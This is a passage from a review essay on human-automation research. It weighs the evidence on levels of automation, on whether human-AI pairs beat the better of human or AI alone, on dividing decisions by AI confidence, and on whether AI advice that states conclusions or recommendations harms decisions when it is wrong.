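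Jamieson and Skraaning have a better answer to the objection about sample size. With eight crews, a comparison between two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is larger than one standard deviation of the crews' individual changes. Many important effects are smaller than that. In *The Harder They Fall?*, they therefore reanalysed their data with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which raised the statistical power to .94. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). Power depends on the size of the effect, so a small loss remains possible, but a loss large enough to worry a control room designer now seems unlikely for this kind of fault.

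The last of the five objections is that the operators' ratings did fit the trade-off. At higher degrees of automation, they reported worse cooperation with the automation and more trouble from being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the research question most directly. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. It is also hard for defenders of the trade-off to rely on such ratings, because people's ratings of their own situation awareness matched objective measures only weakly in Endsley's meta-analysis. The ratings are a reason to look for a problem that the performance measures missed, but they can't establish that it exists.

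Endsley added another objection, which may be more damaging than some of the original five. All four scenarios contained a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews had reason to expect another. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the repeated fault did not become easy, since some crews never solved it and others closed the block valve at different points in different scenarios. This shows that not all the crews had learned the solution, but they could still have learned to watch for trouble. The fault could surprise a crew only in the first of its four scenarios. On average, then, only two crews at each degree of automation met it unprepared, which is too few for any statistical method to reveal much. The air traffic experiments in Australia suggest that earlier exposure matters, since people there seemed to cope better with a failure when they had seen others before it.

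Defenders of the trade-off also have evidence from outside the laboratory. Gawron collected 26 aviation accidents and incidents, and Endsley classes 58 percent of them as cases in which pilots were out of the loop or lacked situation awareness. The pilots were all professionals, so skill does not make anyone immune. That is compatible with the critics' position. They dispute whether the degree of automation predicts how badly it will affect skilled people, which a list of accidents cannot settle.

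### A simpler plant with the opposite result

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) had found the trade-off in a task that also resembled running a plant. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wanted to study automation for new kinds of reactor but had trouble finding trained operators, so they built a mock chemical plant that psychology students could learn to run with little training. In their second experiment with it, they compared manual control, two intermediate arrangements and full automation.

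More automation improved performance in normal operation but reduced situation awareness and performance during faults. Manual control was worse than full automation in normal conditions but better when the automation failed. One of the two intermediate arrangements let the operator choose which tasks to delegate, which the researchers had hoped would avoid the trade-off. It came closer to full automation in normal operation than the other did, but it did not improve awareness or fault handling.

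The contrast with the licensed crews fits the critics' view that the trade-off occurs only in simple tasks. But the automation itself failed in the Idaho experiment, whereas a valve failed in the control-room experiment. The experiments therefore differ in both how realistic the work was and what went wrong, and either difference could explain the results. An experiment in which licensed crews lose their aid, or receive wrong instructions from it, would help to separate the two explanations.

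### When the middle of the scale is worst

Some results conflict with a simple ranking even in the laboratory. One comes from a 1999 experiment by Endsley herself and David Kaber, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They had 30 people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out. The automation failed several times.

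Part of the outcome fits the trade-off well. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only in normal conditions, and they recovered from failures less well when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Similarly, in the Berlin experiment, only the group whose aid had acted for them showed a loss after a breakdown.

When the computer selected the decision, people had lower workload and higher situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. These results fit less well, because awareness should have fallen if the stage boundary lies where the machine starts to choose. To explain results of this kind, Endsley has since suggested that automation frees attention people can use to follow the situation, but that the advantage disappears when other tasks compete for that attention. This explanation is plausible, and it makes situation awareness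 depend on what else the person has to do as well as on the degree of automation.

When people and the computer generated options together, they did significantly worse than either did alone. This is the most awkward result for the view that degree of automation predicts performance. On a scale of automation, sharing the work comes between leaving it to the person and giving it to the machine. Even if the steps on the scale differ in size, their order cannot explain why performance falls at the middle step and rises again at the next. One possible reason is that people have to compare the computer's options with their own, which takes time and attention. The study had thirty participants and one task, too few to establish a general law. Still, an aid that lists possible treatments for a physician to consider alongside her own ideas works in much the same way, and its middle position on the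 scale is not evidence that it is a safe compromise.

### Whether automation has degrees

The critics also doubt that "more automation" describes a single quantity. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue against deciding "who does what" by comparing what people and machines do well. (MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list.) Automation also changes the rest of the job, and people have to adapt their skills and routines, so Dekker and Woods would rather ask how people and machines can work together.

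Suppose a hospital replaces a program that lists possible diagnoses with one that recommends a treatment. By the usual scale, the physician now does less of the work. But she may also have to explain to patients why she departs from the recommendation, and agree with the nurses on who responds when the recommendation changes overnight. If these new duties cause most of the errors, a scale that measures only the work the machine has taken over won't show where the errors come from.

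Jamieson and Skraaning faced such questions when they helped plan highly automated nuclear plants. The designers needed to know whether a crew should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that communicated on behalf of them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with it. Research on levels of automation gave no useful guidance. The objection is limited, though, because knowing that automation changes the work is not enough to identify which changes will be harmful. Jamieson and Skraaning also warn against replacing levels with another single idea such as teamwork or trust.

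The Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint government and industry body, reported in 2013 that several airlines had begun with policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After using these policies in training and operations, several concluded that no such hierarchy existed. An airliner has an autopilot, an automatic throttle, a flight director that displays guidance, and a flight management computer, and pilots can use these in different combinations. A pilot who steers by hand while the throttle is automatic is using neither more nor less automation than one who does the reverse. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

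This is an example from a working cockpit of the same problem as the two hospital systems, which no one can rank by degree of automation. The problem limits how often anyone can use the result of the 2014 meta-analysis, because the systems people actually have to choose between may be impossible to rank.

Engineers who automate oil drilling had a similar experience. At a 2014 workshop, a speaker from Schlumberger said that a technical group had discussed two well-known scales of automation over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. The car industry, by contrast, adopted six levels for automated driving. Jamieson and Skraaning note that its standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in how a car moves. The levels are simpler than the automation in real cars partly because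 the standard excludes such systems.

### Whether a weak prediction is better than none

Kaber also came to criticise the scales he had helped develop, though more mildly. In 2018 he acknowledged that experiments on levels of automation gave conflicting results and that the theory predicted actual behaviour poorly. He still wanted to keep the levels, because they are convenient and designers have nothing better, but he proposed adding more detail. In a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) repeated that researchers need to describe how people actually respond to various levels to build detailed frameworks for design.

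Jamieson and Skraaning reject this defence. They doubt that finer categories will predict better when coarser ones have failed for 65 years, and they do not think a theory should be kept just because nobody has a replacement. They also doubt that researchers will ever collect enough data to make detailed predictions, and they quote Harold Price's 1985 judgement that "such data do not now exist, and they probably never will."

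Kaber is right that a rough guide can be useful, but only if people treat it as one. If a designer uses the levels to think of possible problems, mistakes in the levels do little harm. The harm could be serious if a hospital skips testing an aid because it only diagnoses and so has a low degree of automation.

Endsley defends the trade-off differently. She argues that automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, so a few experiments without such problems do not refute the trade-off. She lists several things that change the probability, including competing tasks, training, time on the task and how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing. This is a reasonable reading of mixed results, but it also supports much of the critics' case, because a designer would need to know about all these conditions to predict how a particular system will affect its users.

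### What this would mean for AI aids

If the critics are right, nobody can assume that professionals' performance will drop more when a more automated AI aid fails. But the experiments with professionals are too few and too small to show that skill protects them. A hospital that wants to know how well its physicians will work with a program that recommends treatments has to test the program with those physicians, or with people who do very similar work.

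The dispute over the control room experiment shows what such a test would need. The aid itself has to fail, and the experimenters should test wrong recommendations separately from outages and measure how much the aid helps when it works. They should also ask the physician about the patient's current condition, such as whether the kidneys are failing, as well as which test results generally matter.

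The failure also has to be a surprise, and each physician can meet an aid's first serious error only once, so the test needs many physicians. Suppose 50 percent of physicians miss that error with a less automated aid and 65 percent miss it with a more automated one. A hospital would need about 170 physicians for each aid, or 340 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Few hospitals could test that many for one program, and they might have to repeat the test when the developer releases a new version.

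Several hospitals could share the cost of a trial, but they would still have to choose which aids to test first. Degree of automation may help with that choice even if the critics are right that it predicts poorly. There is more reason to test a program early if it takes over selecting and ordering drugs than if it highlights an abnormal reading, as long as nobody mistakes its degree of automation for a trial result.

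## The case for judging AI advice by joint accuracy

Researchers who judge AI advice by joint accuracy test for complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together decide more accurately than either would alone. A pair that fails this test is hard to justify on accuracy, because a hospital, for example, would get more diagnoses right by using only the better of the two.

### One result and two baselines

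Suppose a physician has to judge which of 100 patients have a bloodstream infection. She gets 80 right on her own, and a program gets 90 right. When she sees the program's answer before deciding, she gets 85 right, which is five more than she gets alone but five fewer than the program does.

To see where those five went, suppose that her errors and the program's are unrelated:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
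|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 72 | 8 |
| Physician wrong | 18 | 2 |

They agree on 74 patients, so the program's advice matters only for the other 26. Let *r* be the share of the 18 cases in which she accepts the program's correct answer, and *s* the share of the 8 cases in which she keeps her own correct answer. The number of patients she gets right is then

72 + 18*r* + 8*s*

If she settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, *r* and *s* are both one half and she gets 85. If she always defers, she gets 90, the same as the program. To do better than the program, she has to accept more than 10 of its 18 valid corrections if she never gives up a right answer, and more than 14 if she gives up half of her right answers when they disagree. The most she can reach is 98, and only because her errors and the program's are unrelated. If she were right only where the program was also right, she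 could not score above the program's 90.

Experiments on the degree of automation mostly compare an aid with manual work or with a less automated aid. The 2014 meta-analysis, for example, put manual work at the bottom of its ranking and did not measure how well the machine would have done alone. Comparing the aided person with the machine alone had little practical use in a cockpit or control room, where nobody proposed to remove the person. Studies of AI advice make this comparison more often, because a program that reads scans could in principle replace the human reader.

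The two comparisons can give opposite impressions of the same data. In the Berlin experiment with the simulated space capsule, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one wrongly, so an aid working alone would have scored about 95 percent. Students without an aid scored about 91 percent. Students with an aid got practically all of the 18 right, and 24 of the 42 caught the wrong diagnosis, so their joint accuracy was about 98 percent. The experiment is a clear success by that measure, but it is a warning about what happens when the aid is wrong, because students with an aid got the misdiagnosed fault wrong far more often than students without one.

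### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* means that the person and AI together did better than the baseline.

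| Baseline | Experiments covered | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of person and AI | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of person and AI | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of person and AI | Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of person and AI | Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of person and AI | AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

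On average, AI helped people, but the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks (p = .006). About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, and the loss in those tasks is the relevant result for decision aids.

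The comparison is slightly biased against the pair because the baseline is the higher of two measured scores. Chance tends to inflate that score, particularly if the person and the AI are about equally accurate.

Whether people or the AI did better alone made the largest difference to how well the combination worked. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

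A simpler explanation would also fit. Suppose the physician favors her own answers, so that when the program contradicts her, she keeps 90 percent of her right answers but accepts only half of its valid corrections. She then gets about 88 patients right, two fewer than the program alone. If their abilities were swapped, so that she got 90 right alone and the program 80, the same habits would give her about 92, two more than she would get alone. She would be no better at telling when to trust the program, but favoring her own answer causes fewer errors when that answer is usually right.

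Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. This produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces this second difference to −0.20.

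Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, less than 9 percent, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most researchers who study generative AI therefore still make the comparison that human factors researchers made, and an employer cannot learn from their results whether the person improved or worsened the AI's performance. The automated method needs more checking, since the human audits covered just 30 papers at each step. Even so, the newer estimates have the same signs as the older ones and come from an almost entirely different set of experiments.

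The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. It maps what researchers have studied without pooling the effects. Diagnosis was the task in 36 of the studies, and 33 measured how well clinicians performed with the AI. Only two took place in real clinical settings. In 12, the researchers controlled the advice themselves instead of using a real AI.

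Jackson and colleagues begin with a trial in which a chatbot did better than physicians at diagnostic reasoning, yet physicians with access to it did no better than those without. In their review, the effects of clinicians' expertise and of explanations varied from study to study. The thirteen studies that distinguished correct from incorrect advice often found that incorrect advice made diagnoses worse. Clinicians resisted it somewhat, agreeing with it less often than with correct advice.

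Jackson and colleagues recommend that designers help clinicians accept advice only when it deserves trust, rather than try to raise trust in general. The arithmetic of the 26 disagreements supports this recommendation. More trust raises *r* but tends to lower *s*, and a physician who always defers to the program gets 90 right, the same as the program alone. To do better, she has to accept most of its valid corrections and still keep enough of her own right answers.

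### Dividing the work by case

In an experiment with more than 225 radiologists, the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but on average its advice made no difference to their accuracy. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, one of the economists who ran the experiment, explained that the radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

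If AI advice helps with some cases and harms others, a hospital can let the AI decide the cases where its estimate has high confidence and leave the rest to physicians. Dividing the work by case differs from dividing it by stage, where the machine does the same part of the job for every patient. It also has no clear place in a ranking by degree of automation, because the system is fully automatic for some patients and may give no help with others.

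Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to choose the dividing line, and tested the method on fact-checking. Their AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the statements with a score of 0.7, 70 percent are in fact true. If the AI decides alone, it calls a statement true when *x* is above one half and false otherwise, and it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees the score *x* judges the statement correctly. The AI should then decide alone whenever

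max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

At a score of 0.95, for example, the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and a person should decide only if people who see that score are right more often.

The function *V* is what economists call a sufficient statistic, because a designer needs to know nothing else about how people behave. As long as *V* captures the result, it does not matter whether people distrust the AI, overestimate themselves or stop making an effort. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on how the designer arrived at it. If that holds, one experiment is enough to predict the accuracy of any arrangement, including untried ones.

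To estimate *V*, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 Americans online in 2024. Each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia and earned a 35-cent bonus for each correct answer. With each statement, they saw a score from the language model GPT-4o and a link to a Google search. When the score was 0.5, where the AI can only guess, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they were right less often than the AI, so the best arrangement was to automate those statements and leave the rest to people.

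A second experiment tested this arrangement and four others on new participants. The AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time.

| Who decides | What the person sees | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise the person | Exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise the person | No score for the individual statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
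| Always the person | Exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Always the person | One of three scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Always the person | No score for the individual statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

When people made every decision with the AI's score in front of them, they did better than people without it but slightly worse than the AI alone, the same pattern as with the physician's 85 patients. Dividing the statements between people and the AI beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the score for the statements left to them added only another 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = .44). Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work rather than from the advice. Dividing the work also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

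The predictions were good, but without scores people did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI is sure about are also somewhat easier for people. A hospital that divided its work this way should therefore expect the patients left to its physicians to be harder than average to diagnose.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which is right about 86.4 percent of the time. People would still be given 13.9 percent of the statements to judge, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, but they would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people made every decision after seeing the model's score, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. These calculations use the 2024 data and assume that people would respond to a given score from the new model as they did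 to the same score from the old one. They suggest that as AI improves, giving a person the final say becomes harder to defend on grounds of average accuracy.

There is little direct evidence from other tasks. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In these experiments, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval includes zero (−0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results against both baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

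### Who draws the line

Agarwal and colleagues could place the dividing line because they had tens of thousands of statements with known answers. Without such data, a person has to judge case by case whether to hand a decision to the AI. That requires knowing how reliable the AI is on similar cases and how reliable they are themselves.

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI agents, describes a study by Pinski and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI delegated more in line with their own assessments. Such knowledge helps only if those assessments are sound, and the fact-checkers' often were not, since 29 percent of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. The AI can also choose which cases to delegate to people. In work by Hemmer and colleagues that the review describes, this improved people's performance and satisfaction,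 whether or not they knew the AI was choosing their cases.

People can also judge an AI better if they see the information it uses. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), researchers gave people the same information about the surroundings that the AI used for its recommendations. This made people better at recognising wrong recommendations, but the task took more mental effort. Counting only correct decisions would miss this extra effort, which human factors researchers routinely measure as workload.

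Some conditions make it easier to delegate well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 people and 16 AI agents played 24 question-answering games. The AI agents beat the human teams, but the researchers report that people and AI together achieved more than the sum of their parts. The questions were designed to exploit known weaknesses of AI, so people could help more often than usual and could probably tell more easily when they could help. An AI's mistakes in the workplace may be much less predictable.

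### Control and persuasion

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that handing cases to an AI need not mean giving up control of them, because automation and human control are two separate dimensions. He blames Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for the belief that more of one must mean less of the other. A piano has little automation and leaves the player in full control, while an airbag is highly automatic and leaves the driver none, since there is no time to intervene. A modern camera is high on both, because it does much of the work automatically while the photographer still feels in charge.

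Shneiderman supports this with examples of good and bad design rather than experiments. The claim is also limited, because either the physician or the program must make the final choice in any single decision. Automation and human control can vary independently when there are several things to control. If a program decides the clear cases, physicians can still set its confidence threshold, reopen any case and switch it off. Such a hospital would have more automation than one where a program only advises, but its physicians might have more control than colleagues who must justify every departure from the advice.

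A person can also matter without making decisions more accurate, as Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, a study with a large German savings bank. They first had bankers review an AI's advice on investing in personal loans and make the final decision on what to recommend. The bankers changed the kind of advice but left its average quality about the same, so by joint accuracy they added nothing.

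The researchers next offered the advice to customers visiting the bank, who had money from the experiment to invest. Each customer made a decision, received advice and then decided again. Some got the AI's advice, some got the AI's advice after a banker had reviewed it, and some got the reviewed advice with a label that mentioned only the banker. Customers followed the reviewed advice more closely than the unreviewed advice, particularly for riskier loans, and earned more as a result. Leaving the AI off the label made no significant difference, so customers probably didn't follow the reviewed advice more closely out of a belief that banker and AI together gave better advice. A further online experiment pointed to emotional trust in the human adviser as the reason.

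A count of correct recommendations would miss this benefit, because good advice does not help someone who ignores it. But the customers gained only because the advice was good. The same trust would have made bad advice more persuasive, and a bank could exploit it by putting a banker's name on recommendations that the banker had barely checked. Yang and colleagues recognise that giving a human the final say can reduce aversion to algorithmic advice "for better or worse".

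### What average accuracy leaves out

The main reply from human factors research is that average accuracy hides rare but harmful failures. Suppose the program's ten errors in 100 patients are two missed infections and eight needless treatments, while the physician and program together make 15 errors, all needless treatments. The program is more accurate on average, but patients are better off with the pair if missing an infection does more than three and a half times as much harm as a needless treatment.

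Researchers can meet this part of the reply by weighting errors by their harm. The method Agarwal and colleagues used also works for measurable goals other than accuracy. Rare failures are harder to handle because an experiment may not contain any. The median study in the medical review had 86 participants. Each would have to judge more than 100 cases for an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases to appear once on average. The flight control software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Shneiderman's example of excessive automation, depended on a single sensor and was not mentioned in the pilots' manual. Nearly every flight ended safely, so an average over flights would have given little warning.

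Dividing the work by case makes this problem worse in one respect, because it removes the person from the cases where the AI is confident. Even when scores are calibrated, one in 20 answers scored 0.95 is wrong, and nobody is checking those answers. Scores can also become unreliable when circumstances change. A designer can recalibrate them if the change is slow, as Agarwal and colleagues note, but a new scanner or a new disease could make confident answers wrong before anyone has the data to recalibrate.

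The pooled experiments also measure performance while the AI is available. Vaccaro and colleagues warn in their 2026 analysis that their estimates do not cover longer-term effects, such as whether people keep their skills. A hospital could choose the arrangement that was most accurate in every trial and still not know how well its physicians would perform without the AI during an outage.

But giving physicians the final say doesn't guarantee that rare errors are caught either. Physicians have to notice the errors, and in the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, wrong advice often made clinicians' diagnoses worse. A hospital could instead let the program decide the cases where its confidence is high and have physicians diagnose a random sample of them without seeing its answers. This would catch few individual errors in time to help the patient, but it would reveal when the program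 had begun to fail. If the error rate in these cases rose from 5 percent to 15 percent, a sample of 100 would contain about 15 errors instead of 5.

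## Whether AI advice informs a decision or makes it

If losses do grow sharply at the stage boundary, where a machine starts to select the decision, a hospital that buys an AI program needs to know whether the program informs a decision or selects it. Critics of the trade-off doubt that this distinction predicts much. Researchers who judge AI advice by joint accuracy don't need the distinction, because they measure the result directly.

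### When a diagnosis settles the treatment

Suppose a program examines a photograph of a mole and reports "malignant, 92%". Under the four stages of automation, this is information analysis, because the program has not named a treatment. But if a dermatologist removes every mole that is probably malignant, the report is in effect a recommendation to operate. A physician has much more left to decide when a program reports that a feverish patient has a bloodstream infection, because she still has to choose a drug and a dose and look for the source of the infection.

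How much a probability leaves open also depends on how far it is from the point at which the physician would act. Let *c* be the harm of removing a harmless mole and *m* the harm of leaving a malignant one. If the probability of malignancy is *p*, leaving the mole does *pm* of harm on average and removing it does (1 − *p*)*c*. She should therefore remove it when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If *m* is nine times *c*, the threshold is 0.1. To bring the probability below that threshold from a score of 0.92, she would need evidence of her own that is over 100 times as likely with a harmless mole as with a malignant one. From a score of 0.12, evidence that is 1.3 times as likely with a harmless mole would be enough. The program therefore practically makes the decision for the patient who scores 0.92, but only informs it for the patient who scores 0.12.

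Some programs show only "malignant" or "benign". Their developers have already chosen a threshold, and so decided how many needless operations they would accept to avoid one missed cancer. A dermatologist might choose a different threshold, but she cannot tell from the label whether the score was 0.92 or 0.12.

Some reviewers class a complete analysis as a recommendation. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) collected 37 studies of AI that helps people interpret data. Many of the systems did the whole analysis, such as finding which students needed help, and users could only agree or disagree. Ziadeh and Knoche put these systems at level 4 of the ten-level scale, where the computer suggests one option. Findings at that level were mixed on whether experts in the subject showed automation bias, so the level alone was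 not enough to predict it.

### When the aid is wrong

*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) compared the two kinds of help in a simulated air defence task, where people had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some saw the aid's identification of each aircraft, some saw its recommendation, and some saw both. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered less among those who saw only the identification.

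*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports an experiment on how pilots respond to icing. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail call for nearly opposite responses, and a pilot who confuses them can make a stall worse. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. One group had no aid, another had a display showing where the ice was, and the third had a display showing how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those without an aid, and the loss was larger with the display showing how to respond.

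This result is relevant to "malignant, 92%" because the location of the ice, like that diagnosis, largely determines what to do. The pilots with the status display still had to work out the response themselves, and that small step seems to have given some protection. Each group had nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) also varied the level of the recommendations. Eighteen people had to match friendly units to enemy targets. One aid supplied relevant information, such as distances. Three others recommended matches by listing all the options, the best three or only the best one. When the aids were right 80 percent of the time, wrong output reduced accuracy more with each of the three recommending aids than with the information aid. The information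 aid lost this advantage when the aids were right only 60 percent of the time, and accuracy suffered with both kinds.

The Berlin experiment found no such advantage, since students followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often whether or not the aid also gave advice. One possible reason is that the Berlin aid stated a conclusion, while the information aid in the targeting task supplied facts and left people to draw their own. If this difference is what matters, most diagnostic AI is the riskier kind because it states conclusions, even though it only analyses. The icing experiment fits this explanation less well, because its status display also stated a conclusion but did less harm than commands.

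### When the aid is right

Even a correct recommendation might do harm. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with chess, where a program's advice is very accurate and researchers can easily measure the quality of each decision. They describe the experiment in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (INSEAD Knowledge). About 300 players from 55 countries took part, from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held master titles.

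The participants played full games under three conditions. In some games, the program gave what the researchers call an action signal, which showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it gave an attention signal, which marked these moments as important without showing a move. In the rest, players had no help.

Action signals improved the immediate move most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide on later moves. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but players also did better on later moves. Strong players got over 70 percent of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players got less and often needed to see the move.

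A program can therefore leave out the recommendation for strong players and keep most of the benefit. But players did better with either kind of signal than with no help, so the worse play after a recommended move did not cancel the gain from the recommendation. The article does not give the size of that later loss, so it is hard to judge how many recommendations a player would have to receive before attention signals became the better choice.

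Poulidis and colleagues call the later loss the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort. Players moved quickly when the program gave them the answer, and one admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

The recommended moves themselves may also have been part of the problem, for a reason that Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, set out. The value of a move is its immediate reward *r* plus the value *V* of the position it leads to:

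value of a move = *r* + *V*(next position)

A strong chess program calculates *V* by assuming that the player will find the best moves from then on. Suppose one move wins 90 percent of games if the player continues perfectly, but 50 percent if she continues as she normally plays. A simpler move wins 80 percent with perfect play and 65 percent with her normal play. The program recommends the first move, although she would win more often with the second. Similarly, a physician who accepts a recommendation for an unfamiliar drug then has to adjust the dose and recognise its side effects.

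If so, players did worse because they were in positions they did not understand, even if they tried as hard as before. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by recommending moves that suit each player's strength, which would remove the difficult positions but leave the temptation to stop calculating.

Attention signals also convey some information about the answer. A player who learns that a position is critical knows that a strong move exists, and may search until she finds it. A program can give that hint only if it has already analysed the position well. The chess program did so reliably, so the chess results don't show what happens when hints are wrong or missing. In the air traffic experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people did badly when the highlighting they had come to rely on missed a conflict. Signals are also of little use when they come too late. RealKM's *What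 form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026) cites a University of Michigan study in which a sepsis program often flagged patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis.

### When users can ask for the answer

An aid often lets its users choose between a hint and an answer. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week field experiment on this with more than 200 students in chess clubs. All the students played against a program that alerted them to critical positions. If they missed the best move, the program showed it to them afterwards and explained it. Students in one of the two groups also had a button that revealed the best move before they played.

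Both groups improved, but the students with the button had a learning gain of 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for those without it. Both groups could learn the moves they had missed, so the important difference was whether students could see the answer before trying to find it. The loss was mostly in positions that were difficult for the student but within reach. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from less practice.

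Participants in a training experiment pressed a button for recommendations more often as the weeks passed, even though they recognised the risk of relying on it too much. According to Glessmer (2026), who discusses the experiment on her blog, 40 percent would want the option removed from future training. She thinks they wanted to be spared the temptation. If she is right, people's use of recommendations is poor evidence that they want them, at least when they are trying to learn. A physician with a full waiting room has other aims and might reasonably ask for a recommendation every time.

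### Evidence for and against each option

Designers can also remove the recommendation. Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) under the name evaluative AI. An evaluative program presents the evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to weigh it, whereas most programs recommend one option and explain why. For a feverish patient, it might list which readings fit a bloodstream infection and which fit a reaction to a drug.

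This moves the advice back towards analysis on the older scale. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke place ordinary recommendations at a high level of automation, evaluative AI at a moderate level, and programs that only ask questions, such as why the physician has ruled out an infection, at a lower one. They argue that people stay mentally engaged if the program supports their own analysis, whereas a finished recommendation turns them into supervisors. The paper contains no experiment, so the ranking is a hypothesis about engagement.

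Holmberg and colleagues point out that even evaluative AI does part of the analysis separately from the person, because the program produces the evidence by itself. If it lists six findings for an infection and none for a drug reaction, the physician can see which diagnosis the list supports. The format leaves her a real choice only where the evidence is mixed.

There is little experimental evidence on whether the format helps. *Can Less Be More?*, by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, reports a small experiment comparing two programs for diagnosing and treating broken forearms in children. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons. The other gave feedback on hypotheses that users entered themselves. Eleven physicians and ten medical students worked with both. Medical experts wrote the output in advance and made the treatment advice wrong in three of the twelve cases.

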